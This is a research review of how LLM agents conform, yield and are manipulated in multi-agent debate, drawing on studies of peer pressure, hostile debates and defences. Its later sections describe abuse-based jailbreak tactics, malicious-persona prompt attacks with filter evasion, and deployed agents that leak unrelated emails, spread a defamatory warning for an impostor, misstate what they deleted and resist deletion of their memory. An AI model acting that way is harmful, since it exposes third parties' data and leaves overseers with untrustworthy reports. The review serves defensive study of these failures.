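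Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, found that the way a prompt divides a conversation into turns has a similar effect. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 400 MMLU humanities questions for which it assigned the right answer a probability above 80% when answering alone. Three other models supplied arguments for the same wrong answer. Llama then had to choose a letter without reasoning first. The researchers counted a flip when Llama's internal state was closer to the pattern for the wrong letter than to the pattern for the right one.

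The flip rate was 75.75% when the arguments appeared in the user's turn. It rose to 97.75% when the same arguments appeared in the assistant's turns, which normally hold the model's own earlier replies, and to 98.0% when they appeared as tool output. A developer who puts peers' messages in assistant turns or tool output may therefore make an agent much easier to sway.

Seeing its actual earlier answer can make an agent less likely to change that answer when peers disagree. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, asked models factual questions, had three scripted peers give the same wrong answer, and then asked the models again. In some runs, they replaced the model's first answer with the words "answer submitted".

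| Model | Adopted the wrong answer, own answer visible | Adopted the wrong answer, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% |

Hiding an agent's previous answer from it made three models easier to sway and Llama somewhat harder to sway. Llama's prompts had a different format, which may explain part of the difference. For Qwen3.5-4B, at least, the measured rate of conformity could depend almost entirely on whether the agent can see its previous answer.

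### The route through the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal state, a list of numbers, for every token. Attention lets the state at one position take in information from earlier positions, so it is the obvious route from a peer's message to an agent's answer.

Batra and colleagues blocked this route by preventing every position after the peers' messages from attending to them. Measured against the effect of replacing the messages with neutral filler, the block removed 132% of the peers' influence in Llama, 117% in Gemma and 80% in Qwen. A figure above 100% means blocking lowered the margin more than replacing the messages did, and the researchers treat it as removing all of the effect.

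Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid model in which only 8 of the 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 maintain a running summary that the model updates with each token. An attention mask can't remove a peer's message from that summary, which probably explains the remaining 20%. The researchers inferred this without blocking the summary itself, and Qwen was the only hybrid they tested. Tracing peer influence through attention alone may underestimate it in hybrid models.

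Blocking attention only at the last position, where the agent picks its answer, removed about 20% to 30% of the influence. Most of the influence therefore seems to travel through the positions between the messages and the last one, which take in the messages first and then pass the information on.

Kumarappan and Mujoo found that the peers' influence reaches the last position in Llama-3.1-8B mainly between layers 14 and 18. They ran each question with and without peers, then copied the internal state at one layer from the run without peers into the other run. Copying at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, because later layers still took in the peers' influence. Copying at layer 14 began to restore the right answer, and copying at layer 18 or later restored almost 97% of its lost probability. Between layers 14 and 18, restoring the output of attention helped, while restoring the other main component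 of each layer made no measurable difference. Mistral-7B gave nearly the same result.

Kumarappan and Mujoo argue that pressure suppresses the features the model normally uses to answer the question. When they restored the 100 features that pressure had changed most, the probability of the peers' wrong answer fell by 21.9 points on a sample of 50 questions. But the right answer gained only 3.5 of those points, and most of the rest went to the other wrong options, so those features cannot contain everything the model needs to recover its answer.

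Kumarappan and Mujoo compared four model families with their base versions, which have only learned to predict text. On questions that both versions knew, the base version changed its answer at least as often as the fully trained one in 10 of 12 comparisons. The later training therefore can't be the main cause of such yielding in these families, and in some cases it seems to have reduced it. Researchers often blame this training because it rewards models for pleasing people.

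### An agent can give in and keep its premise

A model can switch to the majority's answer without losing the steps that led to its original one. Ni and Zou tested this with questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located, a model must first identify Spain. The peers claim that the answer is Rome, and nobody mentions Spain. Ni and Zou then looked for Spain in the model's internal state as it began to answer.

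The method ranks the tokens that the model is ready to produce at each layer. In agents that gave in, the original intermediate fact appeared among the top 100 tokens more often than an unrelated fact, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B, 24 in Gemma and 3 in Llama. When the agent's own earlier answer was hidden, the difference was between 25 and 43 points in all four models, so the models were not simply recovering the fact from that answer.

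The researchers then strengthened the original fact in the models' internal states. At the best setting, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated fact. Strengthening the original fact had no effect in Gemma or Llama. So at least some Qwen agents that gave in could still use the premise of the right answer, though this doesn't show that they believed it. A vote based on the models' internal states was no more accurate than an ordinary vote after the first round of free debate.

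### One correct dissenter

Kumarappan and Mujoo also replaced one of the three wrong peers with a peer that supported the right answer. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B flipped.

| Where the peers' messages appeared | Three wrong peers | Two wrong, one right with reasons | Two wrong, one right without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn | 75.75% | 5.25% | 13.25% |
| Assistant's turns | 97.75% | 24.50% | 34.75% |
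| Tool output | 97.75% | 44.25% | 55.25% |

A single correct peer cut the flip rate by 54 to 73 points, and a bare statement of the right answer produced 80% to 90% of that reduction. The correct peer also replaced a wrong one, but this was not the main reason for the drop. The flip rate was still only about 21% when three wrong peers remained and a correct one was added in the user's turn.

The prompt's description of the peers may explain part of the effect. Three anonymous arguments for the wrong answer flipped the model's answer on 35.75% of questions, and adding a line saying that all three agreed raised the rate to 81.0%. That line would be false for a panel with a dissenter.

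The dissenter may also help by breaking the peers' unanimity, whatever answer it gives. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), adding a peer with a different wrong answer reduced conformity on MMLU questions in the models that were easiest to sway, much as a wrong dissenter did in Asch's experiments. Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenters always supported the right answer, so their results can't show whether that support or the break in unanimity made the difference.

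These results seem to conflict with those of Soffer and colleagues, who found that one ally among seven peers did little to help smaller models. Kumarappan and Mujoo used only questions that the model already answered confidently, so a correct peer supported an answer the model strongly favoured. Their results also varied widely between models. Three wrong peers in the user's turn flipped Mistral-7B on 87.2% of questions, but Gemma-2-9B on only 15.2% and Qwen2.5-7B on 8.3%, so a dissenter could prevent far fewer flips in the last two.

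### How many independent opinions remain

To measure how much independence agents lose by reading one another, Batra and colleagues calculated a number of effective independent voters.

Give each agent a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let v be the variance of each score, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' scores. The variance of the three agents' average score is then:

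(1/9) × (3v + 6ρv) = (v/3) × (1 + 2ρ)

The three agents contribute 3v, and the six ordered pairs of different agents contribute ρv each. The average of n independent scores has a variance of v/n. Setting the two variances equal gives:

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three agents count as three effective voters if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). For 1.05 effective voters, 1 + 2ρ = 3/1.05 = 2.86, so ρ is about 0.93. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for any number of voters.

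On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, the three debating agents amounted to only 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds, depending on the model. Agents that reflected alone for the same number of rounds amounted to 1.70 to 2.10.

Choosing questions with initial disagreement makes the agents look more independent at the start than they usually are. Across all questions with reference answers, the agents' answers after three rounds were worth 1.07 independent ones in each model with debate, and between 1.27 and 1.62 with reflection. Copies of one model are far from independent even when they never communicate. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two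 Effective Votes* (2026) used the same type of measure and found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes.

A low number of effective voters doesn't always mean that a debate failed. If a debate led all three agents to the right answer on some questions and to the same wrong answer on others, the number would be 1 however many they got right. After twelve rounds of debate, 94% to 99% of the initially divided groups were unanimous, so the number had to be close to 1. When the agents in such groups reflected alone instead, about 36% of the groups became unanimous.

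*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the correlation between agents' errors, ρ, does not by itself determine how much a majority vote improves accuracy. The improvement depends on how often shared errors change which answer wins. Suppose each of three agents is right 70% of the time. If they answer independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If all three copy a single answer 93% of the time and answer independently otherwise, ρ is 0.93 and the majority is right 70.6% of the time, so voting adds almost nothing. Other patterns of shared error with the same correlation could give a different result.

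### More unanimous mistakes

Whether losing independence does harm depends on what the agents agree on, so Batra and colleagues measured wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all three agents give the same wrong answer. The table covers multiple-choice questions that have reference answers and for which the researchers could read every agent's choice.

| Model | Accuracy of first vote | Accuracy after debate | Wrong unanimity after reflection | Wrong unanimity after debate |
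|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.0% | 89.2% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 77.8% | 11.8% | 19.2% |

For Gemma, the researchers report that accuracy rose by 1.2 points and unanimous agreement on a wrong answer rose by 3.6 points. Llama's small gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

Debate can raise wrong unanimity without lowering accuracy because most of the harm occurs in groups where the majority is already wrong. If two of three agents are wrong and the third gives in, the group's decision stays the same, but no disagreement remains to suggest that it might be wrong. For both Qwen and Llama, groups that began with a wrong majority ended unanimous on that answer 76% of the time after debate, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama without communication.

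Dissenters also join majorities that are correct. When a group began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. In Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the group ended up right or wrong, so there is little sign that agents joined a majority more readily when it was correct.

Many systems could send split votes to a person for review, but this check would miss most of the errors that remain after debate, since about 90% of Qwen's and 86% of Llama's were unanimous. Agents disagree more in the votes they cast before reading one another's messages, and a system can save those votes with no extra work.

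## Provocation, insult and emotional pressure

An insult adds no evidence, so an agent that responded only to evidence would treat a rude peer and a polite one alike. Testing whether an agent does this requires changing a message's tone without changing its content, which is difficult because insults often come with an argument. The table shows four messages a peer might send to an agent that has correctly answered B to the price question.

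| | Neutral tone | Hostile tone |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | "It is A." | "It is A, as anyone with a brain can see." |
| Wrong argument | "The two changes cancel, so it is A." | "Even a child knows the two changes cancel. It is A." |

Comparing the columns shows the effect of tone, and comparing the rows shows the effect of the argument. But in the main experiments on hostility, a model writes the hostile messages, so they differ from the polite ones in content as well as tone.

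Emotional pressure is even harder to separate from content, because an appeal to guilt may be justified. If an agent has published someone's private details, that person's angry message contains information about a real mistake. The agent should correct it, but the person's anger doesn't entitle them to whatever they ask for next.

### Hostile debates take longer

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, simulated thousands of one-to-one debates to measure the effects of hostility. Two agents took opposite sides on one of 64 topics, such as whether museums should be free or whether people should keep pets. The researchers gave each agent a persona and told it to convince the other. In the hostile conditions, one agent was mildly, moderately or heavily abusive. The table shows the average number of turns before the agents agreed.

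| Model | No hostility | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.45 | 11.48 | 11.82 | n/a |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 7.69 | 10.91 | 12.53 | 13.37 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.28 | 15.12 | 13.12 | 20.11 |

The Llama figures come from an earlier study by Mangold, in which the model refused to produce enough heavily abusive debates to analyse. Each Llama average covers about 230 debates, compared with about 1,000 for the other models. These samples are large enough to rule out chance as the reason hostile debates took longer than polite ones, but chance could explain Llama's small gap between mild and moderate hostility. Hostility also made debates vary more in length. For Mistral, the standard deviation rose from 3 turns without hostility to about 16 under heavy hostility.

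Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that larger models may cope better, since Llama's debates lengthened least and Mistral's most. Three models from three companies can't establish this, because they also differ in their training. The ranking also doesn't hold under moderate hostility, where debates lengthened by 63% for GPT-OSS and 58% for Mistral, although GPT-OSS has five times as many parameters.

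The researchers also recorded who won, meaning whose opponent gave in. The ranges in the table cover the two sides of a topic.

| Model | Hostile agent won | First speaker won |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60–61% | 68–69% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61–64% | 66% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 74–75% | 58–62% |

With Llama and GPT-OSS, speaking first was a bigger advantage than being hostile, though neither adds evidence. The researchers suggest that the opening argument acts as an anchor, meaning that later judgements stay too close to it. They report the two advantages separately, so it isn't clear whether a hostile agent that speaks second still tends to win.

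They also conclude that greater hostility may backfire with GPT-OSS, but their figures don't test this. The figures show how often each side of the topic won at each level of hostility, with the two shares always adding up to 100%. Under heavy hostility, the side in favour won less often and the side against won more often, but this doesn't show how well the hostile agents did.

### Stubbornness could explain the same results

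Most of these topics have no correct answer, so a concession is neither harmful nor beneficial. The results show which agent gave in, and they could be explained without insults influencing either agent. A model playing a hostile character may concede less often, perhaps because hostile people in its training text rarely admit that an opponent has persuaded them. That alone would make debates longer and give the hostile agent more wins.

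Suppose two polite agents each have a 10% chance of conceding on each of their turns. Their debates will last 10 turns on average, and each agent will win about half. If one becomes hostile and its chance of conceding falls to 5%, debates will last about 13 turns on average and the hostile agent will win about 67% of them, even though the polite agent still has a 10% chance of conceding on each of its turns.

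By the same calculation, using the study's win rates, debates should have lengthened by about 21% for Llama, 25% for GPT-OSS and 50% for Mistral if only the hostile agent became more stubborn. Llama's debates lengthened by 22% to 25%, so the hostile agent's stubbornness is enough to explain the increase. Debates lengthened by more than this calculation implies for GPT-OSS (42% to 74%) and Mistral (58% to 143%). For those models, the polite agents would also have had to concede less often on each turn, which suggests that hostility made them harder to persuade.

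This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that an agent's chance of conceding stays the same throughout a debate and that hostile agents win equally often at every level of hostility. A better test would add a polite agent told to concede rarely. If its debates were as long as the hostile agent's and it won as often, the insults would have had no additional effect on debate length or win rate.

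### Bullying a model that plays a character

*Bullying the Machine* (Xu, Sanghi and Kankanhalli, 2025) tested whether abuse can make a model break its safety rules. An attacking model had five rounds to try to get a target model to explain how to do something harmful, such as rob a bank. The researchers, at the National University of Singapore, used Mistral-7B as the attacker because it rarely refused to bully. They drew nine tactics from research on cyberbullying.

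| Category | Tactics |
|---|---|
| Hostile | Aggression, gaslighting |
| Manipulative | Gradual persuasion, guilt-tripping |
| Sarcastic | Passive aggression, mockery |
| Coercive | False authority, repeated demands, threats |

Gaslighting here means attacking the target's credibility and composure until it gives in. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the word for giving agents a false account of how a game works, with no emotional pressure.

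The targets played characters based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: extroversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each character had a short description that strengthened or weakened one trait, except for an unmodified version used for comparison. One of the main experiments combined these 11 personas with 50 harmful requests and ten approaches (the nine tactics and a plain repetition of the request). Another model, Llama Guard 3, classified each reply as safe or unsafe. The measure, unsafe@k, is the share of conversations in which the target has given at least one unsafe reply by round k.

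Across the four models in the main experiments, targets gave unsafe replies more often when they played characters low in agreeableness or conscientiousness, or high in extroversion. The opposite settings made replies safer, and high neuroticism and low openness made them slightly safer.

Xu and colleagues compare this pattern with research on people, which links vulnerability to bullying with low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high extroversion or neuroticism. The models did not match this research on neuroticism, which made them slightly safer. The other results may have simpler explanations. A character described as careless and quarrelsome might break rules, and a talkative one may write more text that a classifier could flag.

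The descriptions also changed more than one trait at a time. The description meant to lower Llama-3.1-8B's openness raised its conscientiousness score on a personality questionnaire from 42 to 49. That persona's safer replies may therefore have little to do with openness.

### Mockery made some models safer

Gaslighting, passive aggression and mockery produced the highest rates of unsafe replies in the main experiments. A later experiment compared mockery with plain repetition on 520 harmful requests and added a fifth model. The table shows the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply.

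| Target | Repetition, no persona | Mockery, no persona | Repetition, low agreeableness | Mockery, low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 43.1% | 11.4% | 54.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 30.0% | 59.0% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.0% | 7.9% | 39.8% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.4% | 53.1% | 3.3% | 43.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 49.0% | 50.8% | 4.2% | 56.2% |

Mockery greatly raised the unsafe rate for Llama and Qwen3 but lowered it for Mistral and Qwen2.5. Low agreeableness also had opposite effects under plain repetition, raising Mistral's rate by 17 points and lowering Gemma's by 45. Developers can't assume that a tactic or persona will affect a new model the way it affected an earlier one.

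*Bullying the Machine* (2025), NUS Computing's article about the study, suggests that disagreeable characters may bypass safety rules more quickly when provoked. But low agreeableness also raised the unsafe rates of Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 when the attacker only repeated its request, so the effect doesn't require provocation.

Even Llama's large increase under mockery may not be due to the ridicule. The mocking attacker writes a new message each round and may reword the request or add a story around it, whereas the repeating attacker sends the same request every time. A control with new but polite messages would show how much these changes matter. The classifier adds more uncertainty. Llama Guard also flags hate speech, so it might count an abusive reply as unsafe even if the reply explained nothing harmful.

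Xu and colleagues also found that unsafe@k rose with every round, and they suggest that pressure builds up over a conversation. But unsafe@k can't fall, because it counts every conversation that has produced an unsafe reply so far. Even if the chance of an unsafe reply stayed at 5% per round, 23% of conversations would contain one by the fifth round. Showing that pressure builds up would require the rate in each round among targets that had not yet produced an unsafe reply.

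### Guilt and blame in working agents

The bullying study tested models in short, scripted conversations. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with a group of working agents and tried to make them fail. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, files for storing memories, and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it.

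Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The results therefore give some evidence about 2026 models, whereas the hostile debates and the bullying study used models from 2025 or earlier. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not record every failed attempt, so their cases can't show how often such pressure works.

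In the clearest case of emotional pressure, Ash published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained in the public chat that this violated his privacy. Ash apologized and offered to remove his name, which would have been a proportionate remedy, but the researcher rejected the offer and kept demanding more.

Ash deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory files. When he asked to see its main memory file, it showed him only what it had removed. It then offered to delete the whole file, but withdrew the offer because it considered the demand disproportionate. He accused it of lying and told it to leave the server, and it agreed. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to block messages.

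Ash did refuse the researcher's offer to forgive it if it deleted its whole memory file, and it kept refusing when another agent argued that losing its memory would not end its identity. More than an hour into the dispute, Ash's owner told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made this exploitation possible, but they did not test that explanation. The exploitation may also have happened because Ash had no reliable way to decide whose demands to meet, and a single message from its owner reversed its decision to leave. An agent with clear rules about who may change its memory or remove it from a server could apologize and correct the post without making the other concessions.

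Some of the criticism was also accurate. Ash had told the researcher that the record was gone when it had only removed the names from its files. The earlier conversation was still in its prompt, so Ash still knew who the first researcher was, and a second researcher noticed. Ash correctly explained the difference between its files and its prompt, but the explanation sounded evasive. If Ash had described its actions more precisely, its critics would have had less to use against it.

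### Urgency, and cases where agents refused

In another case, a researcher who did not own Ash asked it for help with lost emails and rejected every solution it proposed. He accused it of violating privacy, and it apologized. He then said that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records, mostly unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails.

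It is unclear whether blame and urgency overcame Ash's caution, because Ash never received a polite version of the same request. Doug and Mira moved files, ran commands and disclosed emails for people who were not their owner and who simply asked, so Ash might also have complied without pressure.

A third case, after the two-week trial, combined fear with false authority. A researcher impersonated Ash's owner and claimed that a dangerous man was trying to harm him and others. Ash sent everyone on its mailing list a warning that named the invented man. If the name had belonged to a real person, the message would have damaged his reputation within minutes.

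The agents also refused several requests. One declined to send an email with a forged sender address when a researcher flattered it, and declined again when she called the task a harmless exercise. Jarvis refused to alter a bank account number in stored emails, despite repeated arguments that it was technically able to.

Doug and Mira each received an urgent email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor controlled his accounts. Both refused to help, and Mira listed urgency and the appeal to authority as warning signs. They then checked their owner's identity by asking the chat account that the email had described as stolen. This check could not rule out a theft, because a thief would also have replied that everything was fine.

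This makes their refusal weaker evidence of good judgement. The email was a test, so refusing was correct, but they would probably have given the same answer to an owner who really had lost his accounts. An agent can pass a test that uses only false pleas by refusing every plea, just as it can pass a test whose peers are always wrong by ignoring them.

These cases also don't show that Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to manipulate than Kimi K2.5. Ash faced the guilt and the false emergency, while Doug and Mira received the email about stolen accounts. The researchers did not try the same approach on both models under the same conditions.

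### Malicious personalities, doctors and police

Earlier research changed agents' personalities instead of putting pressure on them. *PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents "dark" traits, such as a disregard for harm and fairness, by adding instructions to the user's request, the agents' system prompts, or both, along with text that encouraged the agents to follow them. This is closer to giving an agent malicious orders than to provoking it, although the paper describes it in psychological terms.

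They tested four multi-agent systems, mostly running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used two measures. The process danger rate is the share of tasks in which at least one agent behaves dangerously at any point. The joint danger rate is the share in which every agent does so in the same round. Without an attack, the process danger rate on harmless tasks was at most 5.6%. With malicious instructions in both places, it was 57.0% for MetaGPT, a system modelled on a software company, and between 94.9% and 100% for the other three.

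In AutoGen, where a planner and an assistant take turns, the attack led to joint danger in the first round on 51.0% of harmless tasks but only 13.6% of harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues think that an openly harmful request triggers a model's safety training, even when the model has been told to be malicious. The joint danger rate also fell in later rounds, perhaps because the dangerous text accumulating in the conversation had the same effect.

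PsySafe tested several defences on 125 tasks with AutoGen. Two defences filtered the user's request, one with GPT-4 and the other with Llama Guard. A "police" agent criticized dangerous output during the conversation. A "doctor" agent gave the other agents a personality test before they acted and rewrote the system prompts of those with worrying scores.

| Defence | Process danger, harmless tasks | Joint danger in round 3, harmless tasks | Process danger, harmful tasks | Joint danger in round 3, harmful tasks |
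|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45.0% | 98.4% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard filter | 98.3% | 45.0% | 49.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4 filter | 83.3% | 38.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Police agent | 100% | 15.0% | 98.4% | 4.6% |
| Doctor agent | 21.6% | 0% | 26.2% | 1.5% |

The police agent couldn't prevent the first dangerous message because it responded only afterwards, but it made the other agents less likely to continue. The GPT-4 filter blocked most harmful tasks until the researchers added text designed to fool it. Process danger on those tasks then returned to 89.2%.

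The doctor agent gave the best protection on harmless tasks, but calling its work therapy is misleading, because it rewrote the agents' system prompts, where the attack had put malicious instructions. This repair is useful when a system's owner controls every prompt, but it would not help against an outside agent whose prompt the owner can't edit, or against a peer that pressures others through ordinary messages.

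The personality test may not be necessary. An agent rates how well 12 descriptions of manipulative, callous or self-centred behaviour fit it, and total scores can range from 12 to 108. Average scores in the four systems ranged from about 26 to 37 without an attack and from about 68 to 88 after the strongest attack. An agent that has been told to be malicious will agree that it is, so the score may only reflect its instructions. Checking the system prompt for malicious instructions might work just as well.

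The score also did not reliably predict behaviour across models. On harmful tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 99.6, yet at least one of its agents behaved dangerously in only 30.8% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower, at 83.3, but at least one of its agents behaved dangerously in 98.4% of cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are immature and that an agent with a safe score can still behave dangerously.

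### What an anxiety score measures

Researchers have also given models questionnaires about anxiety. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), models rated statements such as "I feel agonized over my problems" after a passage about something that causes anxiety, after a passage of neutral facts, and with no passage. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the passages, and the researchers used the same ones for every model. As expected, models scored higher on anxiety after the anxious passages.

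Shapira, Wendler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ben-Zion and colleagues in which traumatic stories raised a language model's anxiety scores and text about meditation and breathing lowered them. They expect guilt and gaslighting to have similar effects and refer to an artificial "depression". But they report only what the agent Ash wrote and did, so the case is not evidence of such a state.

These scores can be interpreted in two ways. One interpretation is that emotional text changes how a model processes later text, and the questionnaire detects that change. The change would matter for safety if it carried over to other tasks, as the link with bias suggests. The other interpretation is that the model is only continuing the text consistently. After a first-person passage about worry, the most natural answer to a question about worry is an anxious one, just as a character described as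 shy would probably say they dislike parties.

Models may also adjust their answers when they are being assessed. Xu and colleagues cite work by Salecha and colleagues in which models answered personality tests in ways that make a person look good. A low anxiety score could then reflect how the model was trained to present itself, and a high score could mean that the passage had overridden that training.

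An experiment could test these explanations by presenting the same frightening passage to a model in two ways. In one condition, the passage would appear as the model's own words. In the other, the model would proofread it as a story about a stranger. In both conditions, the model would then answer the questionnaire and work on an unrelated problem while peers pressed it to change its answers. If the questionnaire scores differed between conditions but the rate of harmful change did not, the scores would reflect the role the model had taken on and be a poor measure of how it copes with pressure.

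## Long disagreements: early agreement, repetition and loss of role

A debate can go wrong even without insults, pleas or dishonest agents. Each turn of a long disagreement adds text for the agents to read and gives them another chance to change their answers. The table describes four possible failures, with examples from the price question, whose correct answer is B (4% lower).

| Failure | What happens | Example |
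|---|---|---|
| Early agreement | The agents settle on an answer before anyone finds the error in it | Two agents answer A, and the third gives up B before anyone has taken 20% off 120 |
| Repetition | Agents restate their arguments instead of answering objections | One agent calculates 96, and another replies "the changes cancel" five turns running |
| Problem drift | The discussion moves away from the question | The agents debate whether shops should advertise such cuts and lose sight of the final price |
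| Role drift | An agent loses the position, persona or commitments in its instructions | An agent representing the customer starts explaining why the shop needs a higher price |

### Agreement before anyone finds the error

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) treat early agreement as sycophancy between agents, which they define as excessive agreement in which an agent puts harmony above its purpose in the debate. A sycophantic debater gives up a correct answer to match a wrong peer, while a sycophantic judge endorses a debater's answer without assessing it, perhaps because it sounds confident.

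They use three measures. The negative agreement rate is how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. The sycophancy score, from 0 to 100, is GPT-5 mini's rating of how far an agent echoes others instead of reasoning independently. The last measure applies to the whole panel:

Disagreement collapse rate = (divided debates that do not end with every agent right) ÷ (all divided debates)

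A debate is divided if the agents disagree at the start and at least one of them is right. The name "collapse rate" is misleading, because the rate also includes debates in which a correct agent keeps its answer to the end but doesn't persuade the others. When a judge decides, only wrong verdicts count toward the rate, so rates with and without a judge aren't directly comparable.

The debates ran for five rounds on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the collapse rate in brackets. "Alone" means the panel's best model answered without a debate.

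| Panel | MMLU-Pro: alone | Debate | Debate with judge | CommonsenseQA: alone | Debate | Debate with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3-32B | 66.5 | 66.6 (62.7) | 71.1 (45.8) | 85.5 | 83.6 (81.7) | 86.7 (41.3) |
| Two Llama 3.3 70B | 62.9 | 62.0 (62.1) | 65.6 (36.8) | 85.0 | 83.7 (86.4) | 85.3 (41.2) |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 66.5 | 65.8 (55.3) | 72.3 (41.6) | 85.5 | 81.0 (80.4) | 86.5 (35.5) |
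| Three Qwen | 66.5 | 72.1 (31.7) | 72.8 (36.4) | 85.5 | 85.6 (43.4) | 86.1 (50.0) |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5 | 73.0 (27.5) | 74.2 (36.8) | 85.5 | 85.9 (43.3) | 86.7 (59.1) |

Without a judge, two debaters gained nothing on MMLU-Pro and lost 1.3 to 4.5 points on CommonsenseQA. Panels of three gained up to 6.5 points over a single agent on MMLU-Pro, but three agents that voted without talking might have gained as much. Adding a judge raised accuracy in every panel. The judge always ran on Qwen3-32B, so it also added a stronger model to the all-Llama panels.

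Across the CommonsenseQA panels, debaters with higher sycophancy scores abandoned correct answers more often (a correlation of 0.90). The correlation between judges' scores and their collapse rates was weaker, at 0.64. Part of the debaters' correlation comes from the method, because GPT-5 mini was instructed to look for answers that had changed to match a peer's when scoring sycophancy.

Yao and colleagues also wrote eight system prompts, ranging from one that puts accuracy first to one that tells the agent to put pleasing its peers ahead of the facts. Two highly agreeable debaters generally did worst. The best of 45 combinations for two Qwen agents scored 83.9% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 83.6% without these prompts. A gain this small could come from picking the best of 45 results. The researchers recommend mixing agreeable and stubborn debaters, although the Qwen–Llama pair did best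 on CommonsenseQA when both were stubborn. Changing the judge's prompt made little difference.

Sycophancy scores were usually lowest in the first round and rose later, so Yao and colleagues suggest stopping after two or three rounds.

### Weaker partners and further rounds

Qwen and Llama had similar ability in those debates. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, combined models that differed more in ability. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini scored 82.6% alone, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. Panels of three debated for two rounds on 100 questions from each of three sets, and the researchers repeated this with five random seeds. The third set, GSM8K, contains school mathematics problems. The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote before and after debate for six of the ten panels.

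| Panel | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
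| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of panel and question set, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but the 12-point loss on MMLU by the panel of one Llama and two Mistral agents is not. The panel of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost accuracy on all three question sets, even though the stronger model was in the majority.

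Some of the losses on CommonsenseQA may occur because some questions have more than one defensible answer. One asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". Agents can argue for either answer at length without finding a decisive error in the other.

The score before debate also depends on how the vote resolves three-way splits. A panel of one GPT-4o mini and two Mistral agents scored 90.2% on GSM8K before debating, although Mistral alone scored only 34.2%. A correct majority requires at least one correct Mistral agent, which is possible on at most about 68% of questions (twice 34.2%). The vote must therefore have settled many three-way splits in favour of GPT-4o mini, and the panel's fall to 87.8% after debate may partly reflect the loss of that advantage.

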